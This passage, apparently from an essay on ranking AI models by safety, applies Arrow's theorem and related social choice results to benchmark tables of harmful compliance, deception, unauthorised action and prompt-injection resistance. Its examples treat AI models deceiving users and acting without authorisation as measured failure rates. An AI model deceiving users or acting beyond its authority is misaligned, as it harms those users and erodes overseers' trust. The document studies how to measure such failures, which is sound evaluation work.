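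Unrelated rankings do not always produce circles. Among three of the models in the 12-model comparison, GLM-5.1 does worst on harmful tasks, GPT-5.4 on prompt injection, and GPT-OSS-120B on breaking rules to meet a target. The fourth test ties all three. Each model is last on one test, so the results are not single-peaked, but majority comparison still ranks GPT-5.4 first, GPT-OSS-120B second and GLM-5.1 third.

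*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a table in which circles do occur. It scores 18 models on three tests: recognising harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless, resisting prompt injection, and not completing harmful tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Recognising harmless records | Resisting injection | Avoiding harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
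| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Claude-3-Haiku beats Gemini-2.5-Flash on two of the three tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash beats GPT-4.1-nano on two, and GPT-4.1-nano beats Claude-3-Haiku on two. The 18 models in the full table form 816 possible trios, and 29 of these (3.6 percent) are circular in the same way, compared with the 5.6 percent expected if each test ranked the models at random. Claude-3-Haiku belongs to 24 of the 29. None of them affects first place, because o3-mini beats each of the other 17 models on at least two tests. The table is therefore enough for a buyer who wants only the safest model, but not for an organisation that wants to publish a complete ranking.

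Wang and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on an apparent trade-off. Across the first seven models they tested, recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A scoring rule designed around the early pattern would have excluded results that soon turned up.

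### Criteria that could not have come out otherwise

These restrictions are regularities in data, and new data can break them. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) argues for a firmer kind of restriction, which follows from what the options and criteria are. He models the choice between scientific theories with two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. One of his examples has seven theories, which can be ordered in 47,293 ways, counting ties. An unrestricted domain for two criteria therefore contains more than 2.2 billion patterns, but at most 511 of them can occur in the example.

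Morreau sees no sense in requiring a rule for ranking theories to handle orders that are impossible. The order by simplicity is rigid, meaning that it could not have been different, because a theory's simplicity depends only on the theory. Fit also depends on the data, so the order by fit can vary, but not in every way. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line.

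Some safety criteria may be rigid in this way. For example, a scorer might count a model as riskier if anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards. Once the developers have released the models, their order on that criterion is fixed. A model and a filtered version of it are a counterpart to the line and the parabola. If the filter only blocks answers, the filtered version cannot comply with more harmful requests than the original did on the same set of answers.

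Failure rates are harder to classify. The scorer does not know them when writing the rule, so Arrow's reason for the condition applies even if they are rigid. One could argue that they are, since a model with fixed internal settings could not have behaved much differently on the same trials. Okasha raises a related doubt about theories. A theory's identity may depend more on its history than on its exact content, in which case the same theory could have been simpler or more complex than it is. A similar question arises for AI models that developers update under the same name.

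Okasha accepts most of what Morreau says about rigidity and admits that he had overlooked it, but he disputes the conclusion that rigidity removes the threat from Arrow's theorem. Arrow's proof needs much less than an unrestricted domain, and since the 1970s economists have found many smaller domains on which the other conditions still conflict. To show that rigidity helps, Morreau would have to produce a rule that meets the other conditions when one criterion is fixed and another can vary freely. Morreau had not done so, and Okasha did not know whether it was possible.

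Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark in a footnote. Such rules exist if there are two criteria and neither has ties. But any three options include at least one pair that a single criterion always decides.

A rule can meet Arrow's other conditions if it doesn't have to handle every pattern of results. Suppose there are two criteria. Harmful compliance always ranks the models A, B, C, while deception can rank them in any order. The rule puts A first and uses deception to order B and C, so it always returns a complete order. It meets weak Pareto because the criteria can never agree on putting another model above A, and the rule follows deception on B and C. It meets independence because the order of each pair doesn't depend on the third model's results. Neither criterion is a dictator, since deception can overrule harmful compliance on B and C but not on the pairs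 that include A.

Rigidity removes the contradiction in this case, but the resulting rule is bad. A stays in first place whether it deceives users in 30 percent of trials or 99 percent. The rule technically satisfies non-dictatorship but does not serve the condition's purpose, which is to let every serious kind of failure count.

### An impossibility from a single table

A scorer could go further and say that only the table of this year's results matters, so nobody has to rank the other patterns that might be possible. Economists made a similar argument about Arrow's theorem, that a society has only one actual set of preferences. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered it with single-profile theorems, in which an impossibility follows from one fixed set of rankings.

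These theorems require variety within one table instead of variety between tables, and they add a condition called neutrality. Under neutrality, if every criterion orders X and Y the same way it orders Z and W, the overall result must also treat the two pairs alike. Independence requires this only for the same pair in different tables. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem: Two Simple Single-Profile Versions* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives short versions of the result, including one for a society of only two people.

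Morreau proves a version for criteria. He calls a set of results rich if, for every possible way of ordering three options on all the criteria, some three options are ordered that way. No rule for rich results can return a complete order and also meet neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, provided the number of criteria is finite. His proof, adapted from one by John Geanakoplos, works as follows for criteria numbered 1 to n:

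1. Find a pair X and Y for which every criterion puts Y ahead. By weak Pareto, Y is ahead overall.
2. Find another pair for which criterion 1 puts X ahead and the rest put Y ahead, then a pair for which criteria 1 and 2 put X ahead, and so on. When all the criteria put X ahead, X is ahead overall.
3. At some point Y stops being strictly ahead. Call the criterion that has just switched d. By neutrality, the same switch happens for every pair with these patterns.
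4. Now take any models P and R such that d puts P ahead of R. By richness, some trio contains two models ordered exactly like P and R, and a third model, Q, that is below both on the criteria before d, between them on d, and above both on the criteria after d.
5. The first model of the trio is at least level with Q, because criteria 1 to d put it ahead and the rest do not. Q is strictly ahead of the last model, because only the criteria before d oppose it.
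6. The first model is therefore ahead of the last, and by neutrality P is ahead of R. Criterion d has decided the pair alone, so it is a dictator.

Morreau constructs a rich set of theories for his small model but leaves open whether real science contains one. The AI safety results published by Wang and colleagues come close to providing one. If the names of the AI models do not matter, three tests can order three models in 36 ways without ties. All 36 patterns occur among their 18 models, although one depends on a difference of 0.01 between two scores. The proof therefore holds for the 147 of the table's 153 pairs that have no ties. Any neutral ranking rule that satisfies weak Pareto and returns a complete order of these models must follow the same single test on all 147 pairs. This result does not apply to tables of seven or fewer models, because seven models form only 35 trios, too few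 to show all 36 patterns.

Single-profile theorems also clarify the argument about future models. A rule published this year will be used to score new models, not the same three models with different results. "A", "B" and "C" will be labels for whichever models developers release next. Morreau points out that variety among labels is really richness, and that treating the labels consistently is really neutrality. The need to plan for unknown models therefore supports his theorem more directly than Arrow's, though the two have much the same consequence for someone who uses only rank orders.

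The remaining condition to question is neutrality. Morreau thinks some departures from neutrality are reasonable, since simplicity may matter more in physics than in ecology. Likewise, a scorer might weigh unauthorised action more heavily for agents that control bank accounts than for chatbots, but applying different standards to two similar chatbots is hard to defend.

Failure rates give a better reason to reject this form of neutrality, which, like Arrow's independence condition, ignores the size of one model's lead over another. A sum of failure rates violates this neutrality but still treats all models alike, because any two pairs of models with the same rates get the same result.

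## Unanimity, overriding criteria and complete rankings

Weak Pareto requires less than neutrality, because it applies only when all the criteria agree. Even when they do, a model can fail less often than another in every way that testers measure, and so seem obviously safer, yet fail more often once people use it.

### Better on every test and worse in use

Suppose a tester divides tasks into easy and hard ones and treats failure on each type as a separate criterion. Customers give model X mostly hard tasks and model Y mostly easy ones:

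| Percent | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 20 | 25 |
| Share of use that is hard | 80 | 20 |
| Failure rate in all use | 16.2 | 6.6 |

X fails in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2 percent of its tasks, and Y fails in 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.6 percent. X does better on both criteria, but its customers see more than twice as many failures per task as Y's customers do.

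This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* explains that a relationship found in every part of a population can reverse in the whole population. Here it reverses because the two models have different mixes of tasks. If the same share h of both models' tasks were hard, X would fail in 1 + 19h percent of tasks and Y in 2 + 23h percent, so X would do better whatever h was. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) states the general principle that a method that helps in every case also helps on average, for any mixture of cases. With 20 percent of Y's tasks hard, X falls behind only if more than about 29 percent of its own tasks are hard.

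The same problem affects vehicle safety research, where a car may have a low crash rate because its drivers use the automation mainly on quiet roads. Goodall (2023) argues in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* that crash rates can be compared only if crashes and exposure (how much and where the vehicles drive) are defined consistently. Goodall therefore controls for road type and driver age. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo produced separate crash benchmarks for freeways and surface streets.

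Whether X and Y are a counterexample to weak Pareto depends on what the scorer is ranking. A buyer wants a model for a given set of tasks. If Y's customers gave their tasks to X, their failure rate would fall from 6.6 to 4.8 percent. If X's customers switched to Y, theirs would rise from 16.2 to 20.4 percent. Both groups should prefer X, as weak Pareto requires. A regulator who wants to know which product currently fails more often has reason to investigate X first. But the regulator is ranking the products as people currently use them, and that ranking depends on which tasks each product is given as well as on its failure rate for each kind of task.

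The regulator would do better to use the number of failures of each type per 100 tasks in actual use as its criteria. X has 0.2 failures on easy tasks and 16 on hard ones, while Y has 1.6 on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones. X is better on the first criterion and Y is better on the second, so weak Pareto does not apply. Adding the two criteria gives the correct totals of 16.2 failures for X and 6.6 for Y.

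Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, similarly defend weak Pareto by correcting the list of criteria. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by unbalancing it. A life with 50 units of pleasure and 50 of meaning might then be better than one with 100 and 51. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it is a third criterion, and the second life does worse on it. Chang also argues that a person can have too much of a good quality, such as talent. Hedden and Muñoz answer that the criterion is then closeness to the ideal amount. An AI model can likewise be too cautious, for example if it refuses every question about medicines. Refusing more often is therefore not in itself a criterion of safety, and testers measure harmful compliance and over-refusal separately.

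Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct way of being good or bad that overall value depends on. This makes weak Pareto almost true by definition, so the dispute becomes which criteria to include. A scorer can call a model safer for leading on every test in a table only if the tests cover everything that matters to the question.

Adding the share of hard tasks as a third criterion would be the simplest repair, but their definition excludes it. In reply to Morreau's example of physics and ecology, they point out that belonging to physics is not a merit in a theory. Likewise, doing hard tasks is not a fault in a model, though failing at them is.

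Giving up weak Pareto would not help the regulator either. If a rule uses only the failure rates on easy and hard tasks, its input is the same whether or not customers use X and Y differently, so it cannot rank Y first only when usage justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weak Pareto as a vestige of welfarism, the view that only people's welfare counts when ranking states of affairs. The safety counterpart is the view that only the criteria count, so a scorer who cares about usage has to include it in the criteria.

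*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides prompt-response pairs into groups and weights each group by its share of the total. Because the groups depend partly on the responses, two models given the same prompts can have different shares in each group. For example, an agent that attempts a long repair where another agent gives up has more chances to fail. It could have a lower failure rate than the other agent in every group and still have a higher failure rate overall.

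Combining results across groups can also hide a decline. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) looked for side effects of training a model to be less biased about one attribute. The combined results showed none, but in ambiguous situations the model became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Agreement among a few broad criteria may therefore disappear when a tester splits them into narrower ones.

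### Letting one criterion override the others

Non-dictatorship is easier to question. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, it seems absurd to let a low rate of minor lies make up for it. A scorer who takes this view can rank models by catastrophic failures, use a second criterion only to break ties, and a third only to break the ties that remain. This is a priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words this way, letter by letter. It produces a complete order for every table, satisfies unanimity, and ranks any two models in a way that doesn't depend on any third, so it meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship.

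Okasha discusses a similar position in science, where a strict empiricist might let a theory's fit to the data override its simplicity and scope. Okasha cites McMullin's view that accuracy is an end in itself, while the other virtues matter only as signs of it. A scorer could likewise say that deception in tests matters mainly as a warning of worse behaviour. Okasha sees two difficulties with the empiricist's position. Someone still has to order the remaining criteria, and real data contain errors. A theory that fits such data perfectly also fits the errors, so a scientist may have good reason to accept a slightly worse fit.

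Both difficulties arise with models A, B and C. No two of them tie on any criterion, so the leading criterion settles the whole order. A comes first if harmful compliance leads, B if deception leads and C if unauthorised action leads. C has only five fewer unauthorised actions than A in 1,000 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If unauthorised action leads, C also ranks above B, although per 1,000 trials of each kind C has 60 more harmful answers and 100 more deceptions than B, and only 15 fewer unauthorised actions.

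When the leading criterion is catastrophic failures, it may affect the ranking too little or too much. If no model has such a failure in 1,000 trials, they all tie on that criterion, although a model with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent would still have no failures about one time in 20. If just one model fails once, it ranks below all the others, regardless of the other scores in the table.

Treating small gaps as ties can bring back the circle. Suppose three models have catastrophic failure rates of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 percent, gaps of less than one point count as ties, and the next criterion ranks the models in the opposite order. The first model beats the third on the leading criterion. On the next criterion, the third beats the second and the second beats the first. Fixed bands, such as 0 to 1 percent and 1 to 2 percent, avoid the circle, but they make the difference between 0.99 and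 1.01 percent decisive.

A large severity weight achieves much of what supporters of an override want. If each unauthorised action counts as 18 other failures, the totals are 49 for A, 50 for B and 39 for C. The order is C, A, B, the same as when unauthorised action has absolute priority. The two methods can give different orders when rates of unauthorised action are close. If B's rate were 1.1 percent instead of 2, its total would fall to 33.8 and it would rank first. The priority ordering would still rank B last, because its rate would be 0.1 percentage points higher than A's.

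A large weight seems a better way than an override to express how serious catastrophic failures are. A supporter of the override could object, with some force, that under any finite weight, preventing enough lies would make up for a catastrophe. But the criteria measure how often failures happen, and strict priority would require a scorer to accept any increase in deception to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. Few people accept such trades in other areas of safety.

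Arrow's definition of a dictator also includes some harmless cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zelig sits on a three-person committee and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. He is therefore always in the majority, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only follows others. A safety test that always gives the same order as at least one of two other tests would likewise be a dictator under a majority count. This can happen only when the domain is restricted, because an unrestricted domain includes cases in which the test disagrees with both others.

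### Leaving some pairs unranked

A scorer can avoid both circles and dictators by ranking one model above another only when it does better on every criterion, and leaving all other pairs unranked. Being unranked is different from being tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good. If A and B were tied, lowering A's deception rate from 30 to 29 percent should put A ahead, but if they are unranked, they can remain so after the change.

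Philosophers disagree about whether such pairs have no order. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, some hold that comparisons with several dimensions are incomplete, while others think they are only vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also raise the possibility that it is vague whether such comparisons are complete. If "safer" is only vague, a scorer could settle some pairs by making the word more precise.

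An incomplete ranking avoids claiming more than the evidence supports, and it can still guide a choice. Weymark (1984) notes in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that if a ranking is transitive, a finite set always contains at least one option that no other option beats. A buyer can therefore discard the beaten models and choose among the rest. But none of A, B and C beats another on every criterion, so the buyer cannot discard any of them.

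Weymark asked which other ranking rules become possible if the result has to be transitive but not complete. The remaining conditions are unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that any such rule gives power to one group of criteria, called an oligarchy, in two ways:

- If every member of the group puts X ahead of Y, then X is ahead overall.
- If two members disagree about which of X and Y is ahead, the pair is unranked.

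Each member therefore has a veto, because no model can rank above or level with another that the member puts ahead of it. A dictator is an oligarchy of one. The invented results show what happens as the group grows:

| Criteria in the group | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A, B, C |
| Harmful compliance and deception | B ahead of C, A unranked |
| Harmful compliance and unauthorised action | A ahead of B, C unranked |
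| Deception and unauthorised action | C ahead of A, B unranked |
| All three | Nothing ranked |

If the rule must treat all criteria alike, the group includes every criterion. A slightly stronger form of Pareto then leaves only one rule, which ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every criterion does.

The proof departs from Arrow's at group contraction, the step that shrinks a decisive group. Suppose that the smallest decisive group consists of harmful compliance and unauthorised action, and consider the invented results:

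1. Both criteria put A ahead of B, so A is ahead of B overall.
2. Suppose C were at least level with A. By transitivity, C would be ahead of B.
3. Only unauthorised action puts C ahead of B. By field expansion, it would then be decisive on its own, so the group would not be the smallest.
4. C is therefore not at least level with A.

A similar argument, using another pattern of results, shows that A does not rank at least as high as C when the two criteria disagree about them. In Arrow's theorem, completeness requires either A or C to rank at least as high as the other, which is how a single criterion ends up deciding. Without completeness, A and C can be left unranked relative to each other.

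Other ways of weakening the condition also lead to vetoes. Allan Gibbard had already studied rules that return a complete result in which strict comparisons are transitive but ties need not be. Under these rules, disagreement within the oligarchy produces a tie, whereas Weymark's rules leave the pair unranked. Blair and Pollak (1982) required only that strict comparisons never form a circle. They proved that when there are more options than voters, some voter can veto at least a certain share of pairs, and that this share approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows. This result would apply to a safety index with three criteria and dozens of models.

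A veto may be less troubling for a criterion than for a citizen, since it could be sensibly cautious not to call a model safer if it deceives people more. But a veto ignores the size of the difference. A and B would still be unranked if A's deception rate fell to 10.1 percent, even though A would then trail by only a tenth of a point on deception and lead by three points on harmful compliance and one point on unauthorised action. Weymark points out that his result also holds for cardinal scores that are not comparable across criteria. A partial ranking based on a range of severity weights can avoid this result, because the weights compare the criteria.

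A buyer can also go wrong by treating unranked models as interchangeable. Suppose a slightly worse version of A has failure rates of 1.5, 31 and 1.5 percent on the three criteria. Neither A nor this version is ranked against B, so the buyer could switch from A to B and then to the worse version, even though A beats that version on every criterion.

Sometimes two models can't be compared even on a single criterion, for example because their developers used different tests. One might then ignore that criterion and rank a model higher if it does better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. Hedden and Muñoz show, following Hare, that this principle can produce a circle. Their example concerns the welfare of three people, but three models can have the same pattern. Suppose results from test 1 can't be compared with results from test 2:

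| Failure rate in percent | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 7 (test 2) | 3 (test 1) | 4 (test 1) |
| Deception | 4 (test 1) | 7 (test 2) | 3 (test 1) |
| Unauthorised action | 3 (test 1) | 4 (test 1) | 7 (test 2) |

For each pair of models, only one criterion has test results for both. On those criteria, K beats L, L beats M and M beats K. To avoid this cycle, the scorer has to require a model to be at least as good on every other criterion before ranking it higher, which leaves all three pairs unranked.

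### Pass-or-fail thresholds

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model on the market may not need a ranking. It can set a maximum failure rate for each criterion and approve every model that stays within all the limits. The decision about each model then depends only on that model's own results, so releasing another model can't change it, and no cyclic ranking can arise.

The choice of cut-offs matters as much as the choice of a leading criterion does in a priority ordering:

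| Maximum rate in percent (harmful compliance, deception, unauthorised action) | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 12, 35, 3 | A, B and C |
| 5, 35, 1.5 | A |
| 5, 15, 3 | B |
| 12, 25, 1.5 | C |
| 5, 15, 1.5 | None |

If the scorer treats pass/fail results as a ranking, with all passing models tied above all failing ones, the ranking is complete and transitive and has no dictator. It breaks weak Pareto, because two models that pass are tied even if one does better on every criterion. Hedden and Muñoz reject a similar view by Hsieh, on which two essays with a grade of B are equally good even if one is better in every relevant respect. That criticism applies only if a pass is supposed to measure how safe a model is, since a regulator can approve two models without claiming they are equally safe.

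Thresholds also violate Arrow's independence condition, because knowing that model A ranks above model B on every criterion doesn't show whether either passes. Applying a threshold requires absolute information, meaning where a model stands relative to a fixed line, but not precise numbers. For example, the pass mark for interpretability could be "Engineers can trace most errors to a cause", even if interpretability grades can only be put in order.

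*A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) adds a fixed line of this kind to ordinal welfare scores and finds new but limited ways around Arrow's theorem. They are limited because, if every model passes on every criterion, the line no longer distinguishes the models and only their rank orders remain. Arrow's theorem then applies again to any rule that ranks these models completely and satisfies weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant scores, so one criterion decides among the models that pass.

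*Social Choice with a Poverty Line* (Maskin 2015) uses more information, namely numerical scores that share a unit and a poverty line that serves as a fixed zero. Under several further conditions, the remaining rule adds the scores but gives those below the line at least as much weight as those above it. A safety scorer could similarly add failure rates and give more weight to any excess over the maximum, which would distinguish a narrow failure from a serious one.

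A regulator can base a cut-off on the scale of use. If customers give a model a million tasks a day and the regulator will tolerate 100 unauthorised actions a day, the maximum rate is 0.01 percent. A, B and C all exceed this limit by a wide margin. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model met it, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the tasks customers give the model.

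## Should a third model change the order of two others?

A pass-or-fail limit lets a regulator judge each model by its own results. Many published rankings instead score a model by how it compares with the other models in the test. Adding model C to the test can then change whether A ranks above B, even though A and B behave exactly as before.

### Two restrictions in one condition

Arrow's independence condition requires the ranking of models A and B to ignore both a third model, C, and the size of the gaps between A's and B's scores. Only the first restriction is plausible for safety tests.

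If retraining cut A's deception rate from 30 percent to 11, still just above B's, a scorer who obeyed the second restriction would have to keep A and B in the same order. It is hard to see why removing almost two thirds of A's deceptions should not affect how its safety compares with B's.

Independence of irrelevant scores lets the scorer use the size of the gaps between A's and B's scores, and excludes only C's scores. A buyer who has narrowed the choice to A and B will not run C, so C's failures cannot harm that buyer's customers. If a ranking obeys the condition, the order of A and B stays valid until someone retests one of them. A developer also cannot push a rival below an existing model by releasing an extra one.

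Arrow's independence condition allows C's release to change the order of A and B if it changes their own scores. This answers an objection based on added harm. If anyone can download C, and C explains how to make a poison, then another model that explains it adds little danger. A scorer might then care less about A's lead over B on harmful compliance, and B might overtake A. This scorer ranks the models by how much harm each adds to what is already possible, and C's release has changed that amount for both A and B.

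Arrow's condition applies to two tables that contain the same models, but a public ranking gains and loses models over time. The natural extension is that adding or removing model C should not change the order of A and B. Ranking models by the sum of their failure rates satisfies this version too.

### Average ranks and win rates

Averaging each model's rank across the tests violates both versions of independence. In the invented results, A, B and C tie at 6 rank points, where fewer is better. Suppose a developer then releases model D, which has failure rates of 2, 40 and 3 percent and is worse than A on every criterion.

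| Place (1 is safest) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Deception | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unauthorised action | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

A now leads. D ranks behind A on every measure, so it doesn't lower A's rank, but on harmful compliance it ranks ahead of B and C and moves each of them down a place. A's developer could have released D to put A in the lead. Adding the failure rates instead gives D a total of 45 and leaves the other three in the order B, C, A.

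Many benchmarks use a win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. When there are no ties, this gives the same order as adding up places. A, B and C each win 3 of their 6 comparisons before D is added. Afterwards, A wins 6 of 9, while B and C each win 5.

Rankings built from people's votes have a similar weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines a ranking in which models compete in pairs and receive Elo ratings, like chess players. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though models with similar ranks moved less. The study also found that 42 percent of models could rise at least one place if a single rival was added or removed. Removing a model also removes its contests, which could shift ranks by chance, so the study compared each case with removing the same number of random contests. For 38 percent of models,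 changing the set of rivals produced a larger rise than random removal could.

### Rescaling by the best and worst model

Using numbers instead of ranks does not guarantee independence. Relative utilitarianism, the method that gives the best model on each criterion 0 and the worst 1, produced totals of 1.33 for A, 1.33 for B and 1.5 for C. Suppose a new model, E, fails at 100, 20 and 1 percent. Its rates of deception and unauthorised action lie within the existing ranges, so only the scores for harmful compliance change:

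| Position within the range (lower is better) | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Deception | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unauthorised action | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 1.83 |

Adding E moves C from last place to first. C's worst result, a 10 percent rate of harmful compliance, used to be at the top of a 9-point range and is now near the bottom of a 99-point range. One point of harmful compliance used to count as much as 2.2 points of deception and now counts as much as 0.2 points. Including one very unsafe model has made its worst failure, harmful compliance, almost irrelevant to the ranking of the others.

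Decision analysts have known about such reversals since 1983, when Belton and Gear found one in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a widely used method for choosing between options on several criteria. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes, as a general explanation, that reversals become inevitable when the number of effectively distinct dimensions among the criteria is less than the number of models minus one. This cannot be true of all scoring methods. A sum of failure rates never reverses two models when a third is added, however few dimensions the criteria have. Average ranks do not reverse them either if every criterion orders the models the same way. Whether reversals can happen depends first on whether the method uses other models' results.

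A scorer can restore independence by fixing the ends of each range in advance. Suppose 0 stands for no failures on every criterion, and 1 stands for 10 percent harmful compliance, 50 percent deception and 5 percent unauthorised action. The totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.5 for C, and E's arrival has no effect on them. (E itself scores 10 on harmful compliance. Capping its score at 1 would hide the difference between 10 percent and 100.)

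These anchors act as severity weights. Dividing harmful compliance by 10 and deception by 50 makes a percentage point of harmful compliance count five times as much as a percentage point of deception. If the scorer instead divides every criterion by 100, the order changes from A, B, C to B, C, A, which is also the order the plain sum gives. Fixed anchors prevent new models from changing the weights, but somebody still has to choose the anchors.

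### Zhang and Hardt's study

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) is the first detailed study of these problems in AI benchmarks. It treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, and distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which average each model's scores across tasks, from ordinal benchmarks, which use only each task's ranking of the models. Most ordinal benchmarks compute win rates.

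Their version of Arrow's theorem covers ordinal benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. It differs from the original mainly in its independence condition, which covers lists of different lengths and with different models. If the first two models on one list compare on each task exactly as the first two on another list do, the benchmark must rank both pairs in the same order. Under this condition, adding a model to a list can't change the order of the first two, a case that Arrow's original wording does not address.

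Win rates break this condition, as an example with nine tasks shows:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after a fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start with 10 wins each. Adding the fourth model brings model 1 to 16 wins and model 2 to 19. (The paper mistakenly gives 17 for model 1, which does not affect the order.) Model 2 gains the most because it beats the fourth model on all nine tasks, just as A gained the most by beating D on all three criteria.

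#### Diversity and sensitivity

The theorem does not show how large the problem is in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured it. Their measure of diversity is based on Kendall's coefficient of concordance and records how much the tasks disagree. With n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)),

where S is found by adding up each model's places, subtracting the average total and summing the squares of the differences. Diversity is 0 if all the tasks give the same order. For A, B and C, every total is 6, so S is 0 and diversity takes its highest value, 1. Adding D makes the totals 6, 7, 7 and 10, which gives S = 9 and a diversity of 0.8.

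Sensitivity measures how much the final ranking shifts after a change that ought to be irrelevant. One version is the share of model pairs that swap order. Another is the largest move by any single model, as a fraction of the largest possible move.

For ordinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change is the addition of models. Zhang and Hardt took the top 20 percent of models in each benchmark, ranked them among themselves and then searched for the group of weaker models whose addition would disturb that order most. For cardinal benchmarks, adding a model has no effect on an average, so they used a different change, replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. If a share a of the key remains correct,

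new score = a × old score + (1 − a) × score expected by chance.

Mixing random answers into a task moves every model's score the same proportion of the way towards the chance score. The models keep their order on that task, and Zhang and Hardt regard the task as essentially the same, so they consider the change irrelevant. They then searched for how much randomness to add to each task to change the final ranking most.

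#### The trade-off

They studied seven cardinal benchmarks and eleven ordinal ones, mostly tests of ability in language, coding and images. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For cardinal benchmarks, the correlation with diversity was 0.96 for swapped pairs and 0.77 for the largest move. For ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Three of the cardinal benchmarks show the range:

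| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM (reasoning, mathematics and science) | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, some model could move at least half of the possible distance. But seven of the eleven contain only 26 models, so the top 20 percent is about five models, and half of the possible distance is two places. The searches also looked for the worst case, so their results are a better guide to what a hostile developer might achieve than to what usually happens when a new model comes out. Still, a shift of two places at the top of a ranking can change which model a buyer picks.

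The results for cardinal benchmarks mean something different. Suppose a faulty grader decides half of the deception trials by coin toss. The recorded rates become 40 percent for A, 30 for B and 35 for C, and the totals become 42, 36 and 45.5. The order changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, but no third model caused the change. The coin tosses halve every gap on deception, which affects the order in the same way as halving deception's severity weight. In their main test, Zhang and Hardt allowed random answers to replace 99 percent or more of a task's answer key, so a task could lose nearly all its influence.

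Their cardinal measure therefore shows how strongly a ranking depends on the weights of its tasks. Scorers should expect this when models have different strengths, and they should not want to remove it entirely, because the order of A and C ought to depend on how much deception matters. The study does give scorers a reason to look for noisy graders, because noise reduces a criterion's weight without anyone deciding to.

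The trade-off is a serious problem for safety rankings based on win rates, because a good set of safety tests should cover different kinds of failure and so will tend to be diverse. But a sum with fixed weights satisfies independence of irrelevant scores no matter how diverse the tests are.

### Later evidence for and against win rates

*Beyond Arrow* confirmed that order reversals are common when a scorer averages places in HELM's results. HELM itself originally used win rates because its tests have different units. Its 2025 edition for general capabilities changed to average scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison. (Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* records that the framework entered maintenance mode in June 2026.)

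Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found an advantage of win rates that Zhang and Hardt had not considered. They asked how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to bring it to the top, assuming that the model then gets a perfect score on each of those tasks. The table gives the result for the median model:

| Tasks needed to reach the top | 57 exam subjects, 22 models | 24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models |
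|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks, pair by pair | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A win rate limits how much a model benefits from a large gain on one task. If scores are added up, a model that improves from 40 to 100 percent correct on one task adds 60 points to its total, which can make up for small deficits on many others. Under a win rate, it gains only by passing the models that were ahead of it on that task.

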